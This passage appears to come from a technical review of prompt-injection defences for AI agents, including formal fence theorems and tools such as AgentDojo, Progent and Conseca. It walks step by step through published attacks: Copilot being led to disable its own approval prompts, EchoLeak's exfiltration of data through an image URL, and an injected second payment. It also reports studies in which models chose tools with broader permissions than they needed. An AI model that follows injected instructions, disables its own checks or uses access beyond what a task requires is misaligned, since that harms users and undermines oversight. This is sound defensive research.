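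Requiring approval of the exact text still lets a little information leak through timing. Suppose the injection tells the agent to send the private data. If the data is identical to the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call and the message goes out one step early. If it differs, the monitor refuses the call and the reply goes out on schedule. The attacker receives one message with the same text either way, but someone who can time it learns whether the private data equals the reply. That reveals almost nothing useful about a long document, but it could matter if the private data and Alice's reply are each a yes or a no.

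Dongol has a version of the theorem for fences that accounts for timing. This version also requires that the secrets don't affect which steps the plan takes.

Dongol treats whatever Alice approves as trusted, so the proof doesn't rule out an email persuading her to approve something harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

The number of messages can also leak a secret. Suppose an agent may fetch only a newsletter's web address. An injection can tell it to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor allows the first call and refuses the second, so anyone who can see the newsletter requests learns whether the secret is 0. This doesn't count as a leak under the version of the definition that ignores timing, because Dongol compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker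 between reads. The fence theorem doesn't depend on this choice, since its proof matches each run with a reference run that has the same visible messages. But an allow-list could be judged "secure" under that definition and still leak secrets this way.

### When an injection changes a value instead of making a call

The fourth condition, one call per injection, excludes a serious kind of attack. Dongol's example is an agent whose plan reads a secret, reads an email and sends the email's text back to its sender. The fence revokes Fetch when the agent reads the email, but the plan still needs the sending tool.

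This time the email contains a small program instead of a single instruction. The program makes no calls and only copies the secret into the variable that holds the email's text. The plan's next step then runs as intended and sends the contents of that variable, which is now the secret. The monitor allows the call because it is part of the plan.

Dongol's remedy is to run injected programs in a sandbox that discards whatever they write. A second theorem shows that a fence is again enough with this sandbox, even if one injected program starts others, provided that the monitor also refuses injected programs' reads. Otherwise, an injected program could request one of two pages on the attacker's server depending on a secret, and the server's owner would see which page it requested.

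This remedy is hard to apply to language models because the model writes much of what a plan sends, and it does so with the attacker's email in its context. In the one-call version of PlanTERS, the model's planned work is a fixed function of the agent's memory, so Dongol assumes that a model under the attacker's influence may insert calls but still writes an honest summary or reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't assume this, so their calendar assistant can end up emailing altered text to the user's boss.

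This hardly matters for the fenced summariser's confidentiality, because only Alice sees the summary. It matters a great deal for an agent with secrets in its memory that reads an email and then sends a reply the model has written. The fence theorem shouldn't reassure the developer of such an agent, even if *R* contains every tool except the one for replying.

### What the harness has to guarantee

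The theorem applies to a real agent only if the harness satisfies seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Trusted software runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change steps | The model decides each planned call itself |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The agent uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
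| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read | The harness loads a document without asking the monitor |
| Silent refusals | A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message or a public log reveals the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Showing Alice a reply loads an image from a server |
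| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content | The agent has a long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to any source that the plan trusts | Alice's calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

Developers can meet some of these conditions fairly easily. According to Dongol, a harness satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads if it carries out every call and fetch itself and checks each one first. But the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested lacked complete mediation, because the shell bypassed the file tool's checks.

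The need for silent refusals is easy to overlook. In one of Dongol's examples, a private setting of Alice's determines whether the agent has a certain internal tool, and an injection makes the model call it. Nobody outside can see the tool being used, but if the attacker can see an error when the monitor refuses the call, they learn the setting. Tool calls often return an error when they fail, which is harmless as long as only the agent receives it.

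Dongol also excludes tools whose answer depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. A search query in the plan might contain Alice's data, and the attacker could choose an answer after seeing the query. In PlanTERS, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and all outside content comes in through separate reads.

The fixed schedule is another simplification. A real injection might contain an instruction to fetch a page only if Alice's balance is above some amount, or to try another tool if the first one fails. The model's calls would then depend on a secret or on the monitor's response. A fence would probably still work, because it refuses the injected call whenever the model makes it, but Dongol leaves these cases to future work.

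### Agents that choose every call as they go

The theorem's largest exclusion is the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks each tool call as it goes. Such an agent has no plan before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Coding agents usually work this way, as do most assistants that have to find out what to do by reading. The harness can still revoke tools at the first untrusted read, and calls to revoked tools still have no effect, but the theorem gives no guarantee for these agents.

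Other proofs about such agents track data instead of comparing the agent with a plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label recording whether it is secret or untrusted. Every operation passes the labels on, and the program can check them before it uses a tool. The paper proves a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it.

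Lean, another proof checker, has verified their theorems. The interpreter in their proofs is also the harness that calls the model, so there are fewer ways for the running software to differ from what was proved. In PlanTERS, someone has to show separately that a harness meets the seven assumptions.

Garby and colleagues accept a stricter standard in exchange for this generality. Noninterference rules out disclosures like the calendar reply unless the developer relabels the data, and each exception needs its own review. Their theorem is about labels and doesn't show when an agent should permanently lose a tool.

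### Secure but useless

A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so neither agent can do anything and their behavior matches. Dongol says developers have to measure task completion separately.

Revoking a tool can even make a secure agent insecure under this definition. Suppose the plan deliberately sends a secret to the attacker, and an injection also makes the agent fetch a web address containing the same secret. The agent counts as secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the developer revokes only the sending tool, the reference agent stops revealing the secret, but the real agent still leaks it through the web address. The attacker learns no more than before, yet the agent now counts as insecure because the reference agent reveals less. A developer who revokes tools one at a time therefore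 has to check the agent again after each change.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that agents with defences that enforce fixed rules appear to complete fewer tasks and process more text than agents with probabilistic defences, which only make attacks less likely to succeed. They argue that such comparisons ignore that an agent needs less human supervision when it provably can't take certain actions, and they propose measuring that too.

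## Three published attacks tested against the rule

The fence theorem covers only leaks. A hijacked agent can also do harm without leaking anything, such as by paying the wrong person. Dongol's second paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, also from November 2026, adds two properties that cover such actions and applies them to models of published attacks, three of them on agents. Reports from the vendors and the people who found the attacks describe what happened in the real products and what changed afterwards.

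### Actions the task would not have caused

An agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can only make it do things that a reference agent could also do. The reference agent never follows injections. It gets the same trusted inputs, such as the user's task, but may read different untrusted content.

In Dongol's main example, Bob has emailed an invoice and the user tells an agent to pay it. The reference agent pays once, using the payee and amount on the invoice. The real agent follows any instructions in the invoice.

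| What the invoice says | What the real agent does | Could the reference agent do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Pays Bob | Yes |
| Change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if the payee field named Mallory |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | Pays Bob and Mallory | No, it never pays twice |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, it never deletes anything for this task |

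The changed payee exposes a weakness in the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names. The user does lose money, as in a successful attack, but an attacker who writes the invoice could simply put Mallory in the payee field, and even an agent that ignores every injection would pay her. The developer should therefore fix the plan, for instance by checking the payee against the user's contacts.

This reasoning assumes that the attacker controls the whole invoice. If Mallory could only add a comment to Bob's genuine invoice, obeying the comment would give her something she did not already have. A model that treats the invoice as a single untrusted text would miss this.

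Formally, each run has a list of its trusted inputs and its effects (the tool calls that the monitor allowed), in the order they happened. If two runs of the real agent have the same trusted inputs but different lists, the reference agent must be able to produce both lists. An agent that always pays both Bob and Mallory therefore passes, because no attacker influences this bug. The order also matters. Suppose the agent normally pays before the user cancels any further payments. If an injection delays the payment until after the cancellation, the list contains the same items in a different order, and a reference agent that respects cancellations can't produce it.

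### Leaks and actions in the same run

Relative security and relative integrity can each hold without the other. Suppose an agent answers every email with the user's calendar, and an injection makes it answer twice. The second reply reveals nothing new, so relative security holds, but it is still a hijack, so relative integrity fails. An agent can also have both properties and still be vulnerable, because each definition may compare it with a different run of the reference agent.

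Dongol gives the example of a support desk agent that reads a customer's credential and order details from trusted records, then reads an email. The agent asks a model whether the email contains the credential and, if the answer is yes, replies with the order details. An attacker who doesn't know the credential sends an email that merely claims to be from a verified customer, and the model accepts it.

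This agent is relatively secure because the reference agent also lets an attacker test guesses at the credential. It has relative integrity because an honest customer who quotes the credential gets the same reply. But the attacker's email works for every customer, whereas no single email makes the reference agent release the details of customers with different credentials.

*Relative robustness* rules this out. It requires relative integrity, and the reference runs that reproduce a leak must also have the same trusted inputs and effects as the runs that leaked. The second requirement alone wouldn't be enough because it doesn't cover runs that leak nothing, such as the one that makes the extra payment to Mallory.

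Real models make the same mistake as the support desk. In the online game Tensor Trust, players write prompts that are supposed to grant access only to someone with the password. Recorded games include 77 prompts that accepted the correct password, rejected a wrong guess, and were attacked with the same 18-character input. That input referred to the password without containing it, and it got past 43 of the prompts. A developer can fix the support desk by having ordinary code compare the credentials. A fence that revokes the reply tool would also stop the attack, but the desk could then no longer reply to anyone.

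Dongol extends the fence theorem to both new properties. In his models of the three attacks on agents, a fence stops each attack, but the drawbacks differ greatly.

| Attack | Relative security | Relative integrity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 (GitHub Copilot) | Holds | Fails | A fence, or settings the agent can't change |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Fails | Holds | A fence |
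| AgentDojo's banking task | Holds | Fails | A fence, or a list of payees for most cases |

A developer who checked only for leaks would have approved two of the three vulnerable agents.

### An agent that switched off its own approval prompts

GitHub Copilot's agent mode works inside code editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code). In mid-2025, it asked the user before it ran a terminal command, but it could edit files in the open project without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, and one setting turned off every approval prompt. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack that uses this:

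1. The attacker hides instructions in a source file, a web page or something else that Copilot will read.
2. Copilot follows them and changes the setting, which takes effect immediately.
3. Copilot runs the attacker's command without asking.

Rehberger's demonstration opened a calculator, but the same steps could install malware. Opening a calculator reveals no secret, so the agent counts as relatively secure. But it lacks relative integrity because the reference agent would never run the command.

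The approval prompt was a restriction that Copilot could undo. A Unix process has the same problem if it drops root but keeps it in its saved user ID. In Dongol's model, a fence therefore has to do two things at the first untrusted read:

| What the fence does | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|
| Turns automatic approval off, but leaves the settings writable | Turn it back on, then run the command |
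| Blocks changes to the settings, but leaves automatic approval as it was | Run the command, if automatic approval was already on |
| Both | Neither |

The fence would have to block writes to every file that other software treats as configuration, whichever tool makes the write. Rehberger also told Microsoft that Copilot could change the project's task definitions or add malicious tool servers. His report adds that developers often use several coding agents, and one could overwrite another's configuration files, which are commonly in the same project folder. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a related attack that its author found during a security review. An injection made Copilot change the command that starts a tool server, and a calculator opened before the author could review the edit. VS Code showed buttons to keep or undo the change, but the new file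 was already on disk and the editor had loaded it.

Dongol's alternative is to keep the configuration out of the agent's reach. VS Code has moved in that direction. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released that September, the agent asks before it edits system folders, anything outside the project, or configuration files whose names begin with a dot. Users also have to opt in to automatic approval of terminal commands in the chat window. The developers renamed the setting that approves everything and didn't carry over old values, because some users had switched it on without understanding it.

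It is less clear when VS Code became safe from the original attack. Rehberger reported it on 29 June 2025 and says Microsoft's August updates fixed it. But MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record with Microsoft's data, lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, a different editor that was fixed in version 17.14.12. GitHub's undated post says confirmation for sensitive files had so far reached only the preview version of VS Code.

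The protection also depends on the user. Dongol's model assumes that the user never approves the dangerous command, but a real user may approve a change to a settings file without reading the prompt closely. Users can also turn prompts off. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a chat command that approves everything automatically and suggested using it with a terminal sandbox. A month later, GitHub (2026) described permission levels that users choose for each session, including one in which agents approve their own actions, so an attacker doesn't need to change any settings.

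### A leak through an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. It couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note in their case study. Researchers at Aim Labs got data out of it anyway. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack works:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections misses them.
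2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and its search brings the email into the context along with internal documents. The email covers many subjects, which makes it more likely to turn up.
3. Copilot writes an answer containing an image, and the image's address includes sensitive data from the context.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and the request carries the data out.

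Microsoft had two more safeguards against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed some link formats. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address passed to it. The request therefore went to an approved domain, which forwarded the data to the attacker.

In Dongol's model, two runs with the same email but different private data load different images, while the reference agent would load the same image in both. The agent therefore leaks, with or without the list of approved domains. It has relative integrity only because Copilot sometimes shows images from honest emails, so the reference agent would load an image with the same address if an honest email happened to contain it. If Copilot answered only in text, loading any image would also violate relative integrity.

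None of the tools on Copilot's list could send a message. The message left when the software that displayed the answer fetched the image without going through the harness. Dongol therefore treats loading an image as a tool call that goes through the monitor, and his fence revokes permission to load images at the first untrusted read. Employees would lose the images in legitimate emails but would still get their answers, so they would lose less than under the other two fences.

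An effective barrier would have to cover links as well as images. Ravia's team first built a version of the attack in which Copilot's answer contained a link that the employee had to click. Blocking images wouldn't stop that version. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had already seen data leak through links in a dozen products.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim contacted Microsoft after finding the flaw in January 2025, and that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft told her that no customers were affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government agency's vulnerability database, rates EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out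 of 10.

Microsoft's statement doesn't explain what changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and some kinds of links from incoming outside content. Stripping them can't be enough on its own, because the dangerous image in EchoLeak was in Copilot's answer, and an email can describe in words how to write one. Dongol leaves this fix to future work.

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its defences included "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". This blocking works whatever the model does, but only against methods Microsoft knows about. A fence removes the channel, so it works whichever notation or approved domain the attacker finds. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another critical flaw that let attackers extract information from the same product. Microsoft had already fixed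 it, but the advisory doesn't identify the channel the data left through.

### A bill that asks for a second payment

The third attack comes from AgentDojo, a research benchmark that tests agents on simulated tasks, so there was no product to fix. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker as well.

In Dongol's model, the agent pays the attacker first and then the bill. The extra transfer reveals nothing that the attacker didn't write, so the agent is relatively secure. But the plan has only one payment command and never returns to it, so the reference agent pays at most once. A run with two payments therefore shows that the real agent lacks relative integrity.

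Revoking the payment tool when the agent reads the bill stops the attacker, but also stops the agent from paying the bill. Reordering the steps wouldn't help, because the agent has to read the bill to find out whom to pay and how much.

Dongol's other repair keeps the payment tool but has the monitor check each payee against a list of the user's known billers. This gives the agent all three properties against any injection that tries to pay an account that isn't on the list, including the benchmark's injection. Splitting the theft into smaller transfers wouldn't help the attacker, since the monitor would refuse each one. Unlike the fence, this repair still lets the agent pay the user's electricity bill.

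The payee list doesn't stop an injection from making the agent pay a listed biller a second time. A dishonest contractor whom the user has paid before could use this to collect twice. The contractor could also write a larger amount on the bill. The list wouldn't prevent this overcharge, and the overcharge wouldn't violate relative integrity, because the reference agent also pays the amount on the bill.

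Dongol shows that the simple invoice agent regains relative integrity if the monitor lets only one action through. But in the banking task, a limit of one payment would not stop the attack, because the attacker's payment comes first and would use up the limit. With both the limit and the list, an attacker could still make the agent send the wrong amount or pay the wrong known biller. If the user instead approved the exact payee and amount, the monitor could refuse any other payment, but the user would have to check the bill.

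## AgentDojo's tool filter: letting the model choose its tools before it reads

In Dongol's models, a person decides which tools the fence revokes. A working agent needs that decision made for every new task, and its own model could make it before reading anything untrusted. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a simple version of this, called a tool filter, on the benchmark that the banking attack comes from.

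### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo simulates four applications. Each has tools, invented data, and places where an attacker could have left text, such as an email or a web page.

| Application | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
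| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

A user task is a request from the user, such as counting today's appointments. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as getting an email with the user's security code. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same application, which gives 629 test cases. Some tasks take up to 18 different tool calls.

Ordinary code does the scoring. After each run, it inspects the simulated data to see whether the agent has done what the user asked and whether it has done what the attacker asked. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three figures:

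- the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it,
- the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack and without harmful side effects,
- the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

AgentDojo's standard attack is a message that claims to come from the user, addresses the model by name and tells it to do the attacker's task first.

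### One question before the task starts

The tool filter adds one step to the usual agent loop. The harness gives the model the user's request and the list of tools, and prompts it to pick the ones the task needs. The harness then removes the others before the agent starts work. For Alice's email summary, the model could keep only the tool for reading email.

The model chooses its tools before it reads untrusted input, so an injection can't influence the choice. The filter is only a partial defense, though, because it keeps every tool the task needs, including any that an injection could misuse.

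With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 57.7 to 7.5 percent, and in this test it didn't make the agent any less useful. Under attack, the agent completed about 56 percent of its tasks with the filter and 50 percent without it. When nobody attacked, the undefended agent completed 69 percent. Debenedetti and colleagues report that with every defence they tried, the agent's completion rate was 15 to 20 points lower under attack, which suggests that the filtered agent completed somewhere above 70 percent when nobody attacked.

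*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) retested the filter on AgentDojo with a later version of GPT-4o and got a less favourable result. The filter reduced task completion and still let some attacks through, which the paper attributes to the fact that it can only keep or remove whole tools. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because *Progent* left out two injection tasks and the attack succeeded against its undefended agent only 39.9 percent of the time. The filter also depends on one model's answer to one short question, so a different version of the model could easily choose different tools.

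These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Almost any defence would look good against an attack that rarely works even without one.

### When the needed tools are enough for the attack

Debenedetti and colleagues give two reasons why the filter fails. One is that in 17 percent of the test cases, the tools the task needs are also enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill must keep the payment tool, which can also pay the attacker.

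That 17 percent is a better guide to the filter's strength than the 7.5 percent, which is the success rate of one fixed message. In 17 percent of cases, an attack remains possible even if the model keeps exactly the tools it needs, so a more persuasive injection could bring the success rate closer to that figure. If the model keeps tools it doesn't need, attacks could be possible in more cases. In the other 83 percent, a model that kept only the tools it needed would leave the attacker without the necessary tools, however persuasive the injection.

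### When nobody can know the tools in advance

The other reason is that an agent sometimes has to read outside content to learn what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues don't say how often this happens, but Ma and colleagues later sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves to that content. They covered three of AgentDojo's four applications and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

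| What the user's request specifies | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | 17 tasks | 18 tasks |
| The action, but not details such as the payee | 36 tasks | 30 tasks |
| Not even the action ("do everything on my to-do list") | 4 tasks | 12 tasks |

Only the tasks in the last row clearly defeat a tool filter, because the model has to guess which tools the to-do list will require. They make up 7 percent of the tasks from AgentDojo and 20 percent of those from AgentDyn. For the tasks in the middle row, the model can usually name the right tool, but the filter can't control what the agent does with it.

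The open-ended tasks are also the easiest to attack. The standard attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent in 87.5 percent of cases where the user left the action open and 43.3 percent where the user specified everything. Ma and colleagues think that people usually give agents the less precise kinds of request, so a benchmark made up mostly of precise ones would overstate how well the filter works.

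### What adaptive attacks have and haven't tested

The adaptive attacks Dongol cites come from Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). According to Ma and colleagues' summary, attackers with full knowledge of each defence and plenty of computing power raised attack success back above 90 percent against many of the defences. But most of the defences they broke reword the prompt or filter the text the model reads, so we can't apply the result to an agent that no longer has its tools.

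Ma and colleagues built a less demanding attack whose only feedback is whether each injection worked. Over six rounds, a second language model takes a ranking of earlier attempts, proposes reasons why some failed and writes a new one. PIGuard, a classifier that deletes suspicious sentences before the agent sees them, had stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted injections succeeded in 28 percent of cases. One made the bill look like an ordinary invoice with an updated payee account, with no instruction for the classifier to detect, and the agent paid it.

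They tested ten defences this way, but not the tool filter. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) didn't test it either. Its attacks on OpenClaw, an agent with real email, chat and file access and a cryptocurrency wallet, succeeded in 10.7 to 29.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. The defence it proposes filters incoming text and then checks each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this defence stopped every attack in the benchmark that would otherwise have succeeded, and it interrupted 1 percent of tool calls in ordinary work. The agent kept all its tools throughout, so this is evidence for checking calls rather than for removing tools.

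The later system most similar to the tool filter is probably AgenTRIM, which narrows the set of tools at each step. Its developers evaluated it on AgentDojo's attacks, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). AgentDojo has kept growing, and *AutoPI* (2026), a November paper on automated attacks, uses a version with 949 test cases.

So none of these three adaptive or more realistic tests shows how well the original filter would resist attacks. The filter has an advantage over PIGuard because rewording an injection can't bring back a removed tool. But the filter wouldn't have stopped the altered invoice, because the agent needed the payment tool anyway.

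### Conseca: a policy that also covers arguments

A more precise policy can restrict how the agent uses a tool it keeps. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a model writes such a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to answer any urgent work emails. The model writes a rule for each tool and gives a reason that a person can check. Under these rules, the agent may send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It may not delete anything.

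The model that writes the policy sees Alice's request, the tools' documentation and whatever else the developer trusts. In the prototype, that includes email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. These trusted details make the policy more precise, but an attacker could put instructions in them. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to hold instructions, and the name of a downloaded file could hold them too.

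Nobody can loosen the policy during the task. A developer may ask the user to approve it at the start, but the prototype has no way for the user to override a refusal later. An agent that must carry out requests in a manager's email runs into the same problem as it would with the tool filter, because the policy has to be ready before anyone knows what the email asks for.

The agent completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 without any policy. A fixed policy that banned only deletion did about as well as Conseca, at 12.2, but didn't stop the agent from forwarding emails when it shouldn't. Writing Conseca's policy can also add several seconds to each task. The evidence on security is thin because Tsai and Bagdasarian planted only one email, with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one,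 where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails.

### Progent: a policy that can change after a read

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, also starts with a policy that a model writes from the user's request and the list of tools. Its rules cover arguments as well, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. Unlike Conseca, Progent can revise the policy as the agent learns more:

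1. After a tool call, a model looks at the request, the tools and the call, but not at the result. It decides whether the result could make a new policy necessary.
2. If so, the model gets to see the result and the current policy, and writes a new one.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy *P*′ allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval.

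Without approval, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, as when a program calls pledge again. An injection might trick the model into removing a permission the task needs, but it can't add one unless the approver agrees.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. The agent then reads the messages, one of which contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. If the model is fooled, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

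The solver flags both proposals but cannot distinguish them, because each adds a permission in response to something the agent read. Whether the attack succeeds depends on who approves the change. Shi and colleagues compared several approval arrangements on AgentDojo.

| Arrangement | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Policy can shrink, but the harness refuses all additions | Below 1.0% |
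| Harness approves all additions automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and all additions | 0% |

Shi and colleagues' headline figure of 1.0 percent comes from the arrangement that approves everything, which they chose as a worst case to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore played no part in that result, which depended on the model not falling for the injections when it updated the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because an injection in a tool's result could lead the model to relax the policy. This criticism applies when the harness approves additions automatically, but not when it refuses them.

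The second and third rows matter most for an agent that gives up permissions permanently. A policy written before the first read and never changed accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful. They made the model's job easier by always allowing harmless tools that only read data, so the model had to predict which changes the agent would need to make, but not everything it would need to look up.

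Progent also did well against Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker. On GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 percent of attacks succeeded, and reworded injections succeeded no more often than the standard message. Ma and colleagues developed the injections against a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test, so a better-prepared attacker might succeed more often. CaMeL, a design that tracks where data comes from, was the most effective defence overall but usually reduced task completion more.

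How much Progent lowers task completion depends heavily on the kind of task. On AgentDojo, completion fell by at most 7 points. On AgentDyn, it fell from 46.7 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 36.7 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash to below 7 percent with both. According to Ma and colleagues, when the user doesn't specify the action, Progent often allows only tools that read, which blocks the user's task along with the attack. But such tasks make up only a fifth of AgentDyn, so Progent must also have blocked many tasks in which the user did specify the action.

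### Who approves a looser policy

Only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo added a permission, so a person reviewing those updates would have little to do. The perfect score for human review is less informative than it looks, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who knows a lot about security and rejects anything suspicious. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been reasonable, but someone who approves that many could easily approve one they should have rejected.

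Other designs put a firm limit on what anyone can add during the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents. Before reading any project text or tool output, a model predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task. If the agent passes work to a second agent, that agent's permissions must stay within the same limit. This closes the gap that pledge leaves by default when one program starts another.

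MiniScope calculates the smallest sufficient set of permissions. It works with OAuth scopes, the named permissions that online services use to limit what an app can do with someone's account. Some scopes include others, so permission to manage a calendar might include permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses these relationships to rank permissions and then solves an optimisation problem to find the lowest-weighted set. But two sets can both be sufficient without either containing the other. "Least privilege" then has no single answer, and the result depends on how the designer weights the permissions.

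The same paper notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with few permissions and requesting more when needed. A daemon does the reverse. An agent that follows the recommendation benefits from having few permissions when it starts reading, but it may have read an injection by the time it requests more.

### Models that ask for more than they need

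All these designs assume a model can judge which permissions a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tests something close to this in 544 scenarios. In each one, the agent has six tools that can all do the job, but three have much broader permissions than necessary. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, it might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can access the whole workspace. The narrower tools sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection, and the agent can then try again or pick another tool.

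Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so most often, at 64.9 percent, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10 percent. Some developers in the seccomp trial made similarly broad choices, although they were trying to restrict a program and the models were only trying to finish a task.

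GPT-5.2 often chose a broader tool only after narrower ones had failed. It did so straight away in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrower tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. This favours making the model choose its tools once, at the start, before any tool has failed. A harness that lets the model request more permissions whenever a tool fails would offer that choice when the model is more likely to pick a broader tool.

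However, the scenarios don't show how well models write policies, because picking one tool to use next is a different task from listing every tool a job might need. AgentDojo's filter has the model list the tools relevant to the task, and in these scenarios a model could reasonably list all six.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models with each tool's level of privilege added to its description. This cut the use of over-powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while adding irrelevant details in the same format had no such effect. When agents were also told to use the least powerful tool that would work, they completed 51.1 percent of scenarios without a broader tool in the best result, up from 18.8 percent. In the remaining scenarios, the agent either used a more powerful tool than it needed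 or didn't finish the task.

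## CaMeL, FIDES and Conflux: agents that must act after reading

A fence suits Alice's email summary because the agent has nothing risky left to do once it has read the email. Many other requests require the agent to act after reading. To answer an email, for example, it has to send a reply, so a fence that revokes the sending tool makes the task impossible. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) listed rules for a model that has seen untrusted text, such as taking no action that an attacker could abuse and producing no links or images that could carry data out. He thought these rules would prevent most of the assistants people want to build.

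The same objection applies to a December 2025 suggestion from the NCSC, which credits the idea to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The NCSC suggests that when a model processes content from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to use Alice's tools, so an agent reading the stranger's email could not use them either. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the idea's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

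How severe the limit is depends on what the agent has to learn from the text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data turn out to be. Write *S*(*d*) for the sequences that solve the task when the data are *d*. The task is data independent if the sets *S*(*d*), taken over all possible *d*, have at least one sequence in common. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks this way, and their percentages work out as follows:

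| What the task requires | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passing untrusted text on | Send my last three emails to a colleague | 26 |
| Having a model process the text, with the same calls every time | Summarise the emails and send the summary | 51 |
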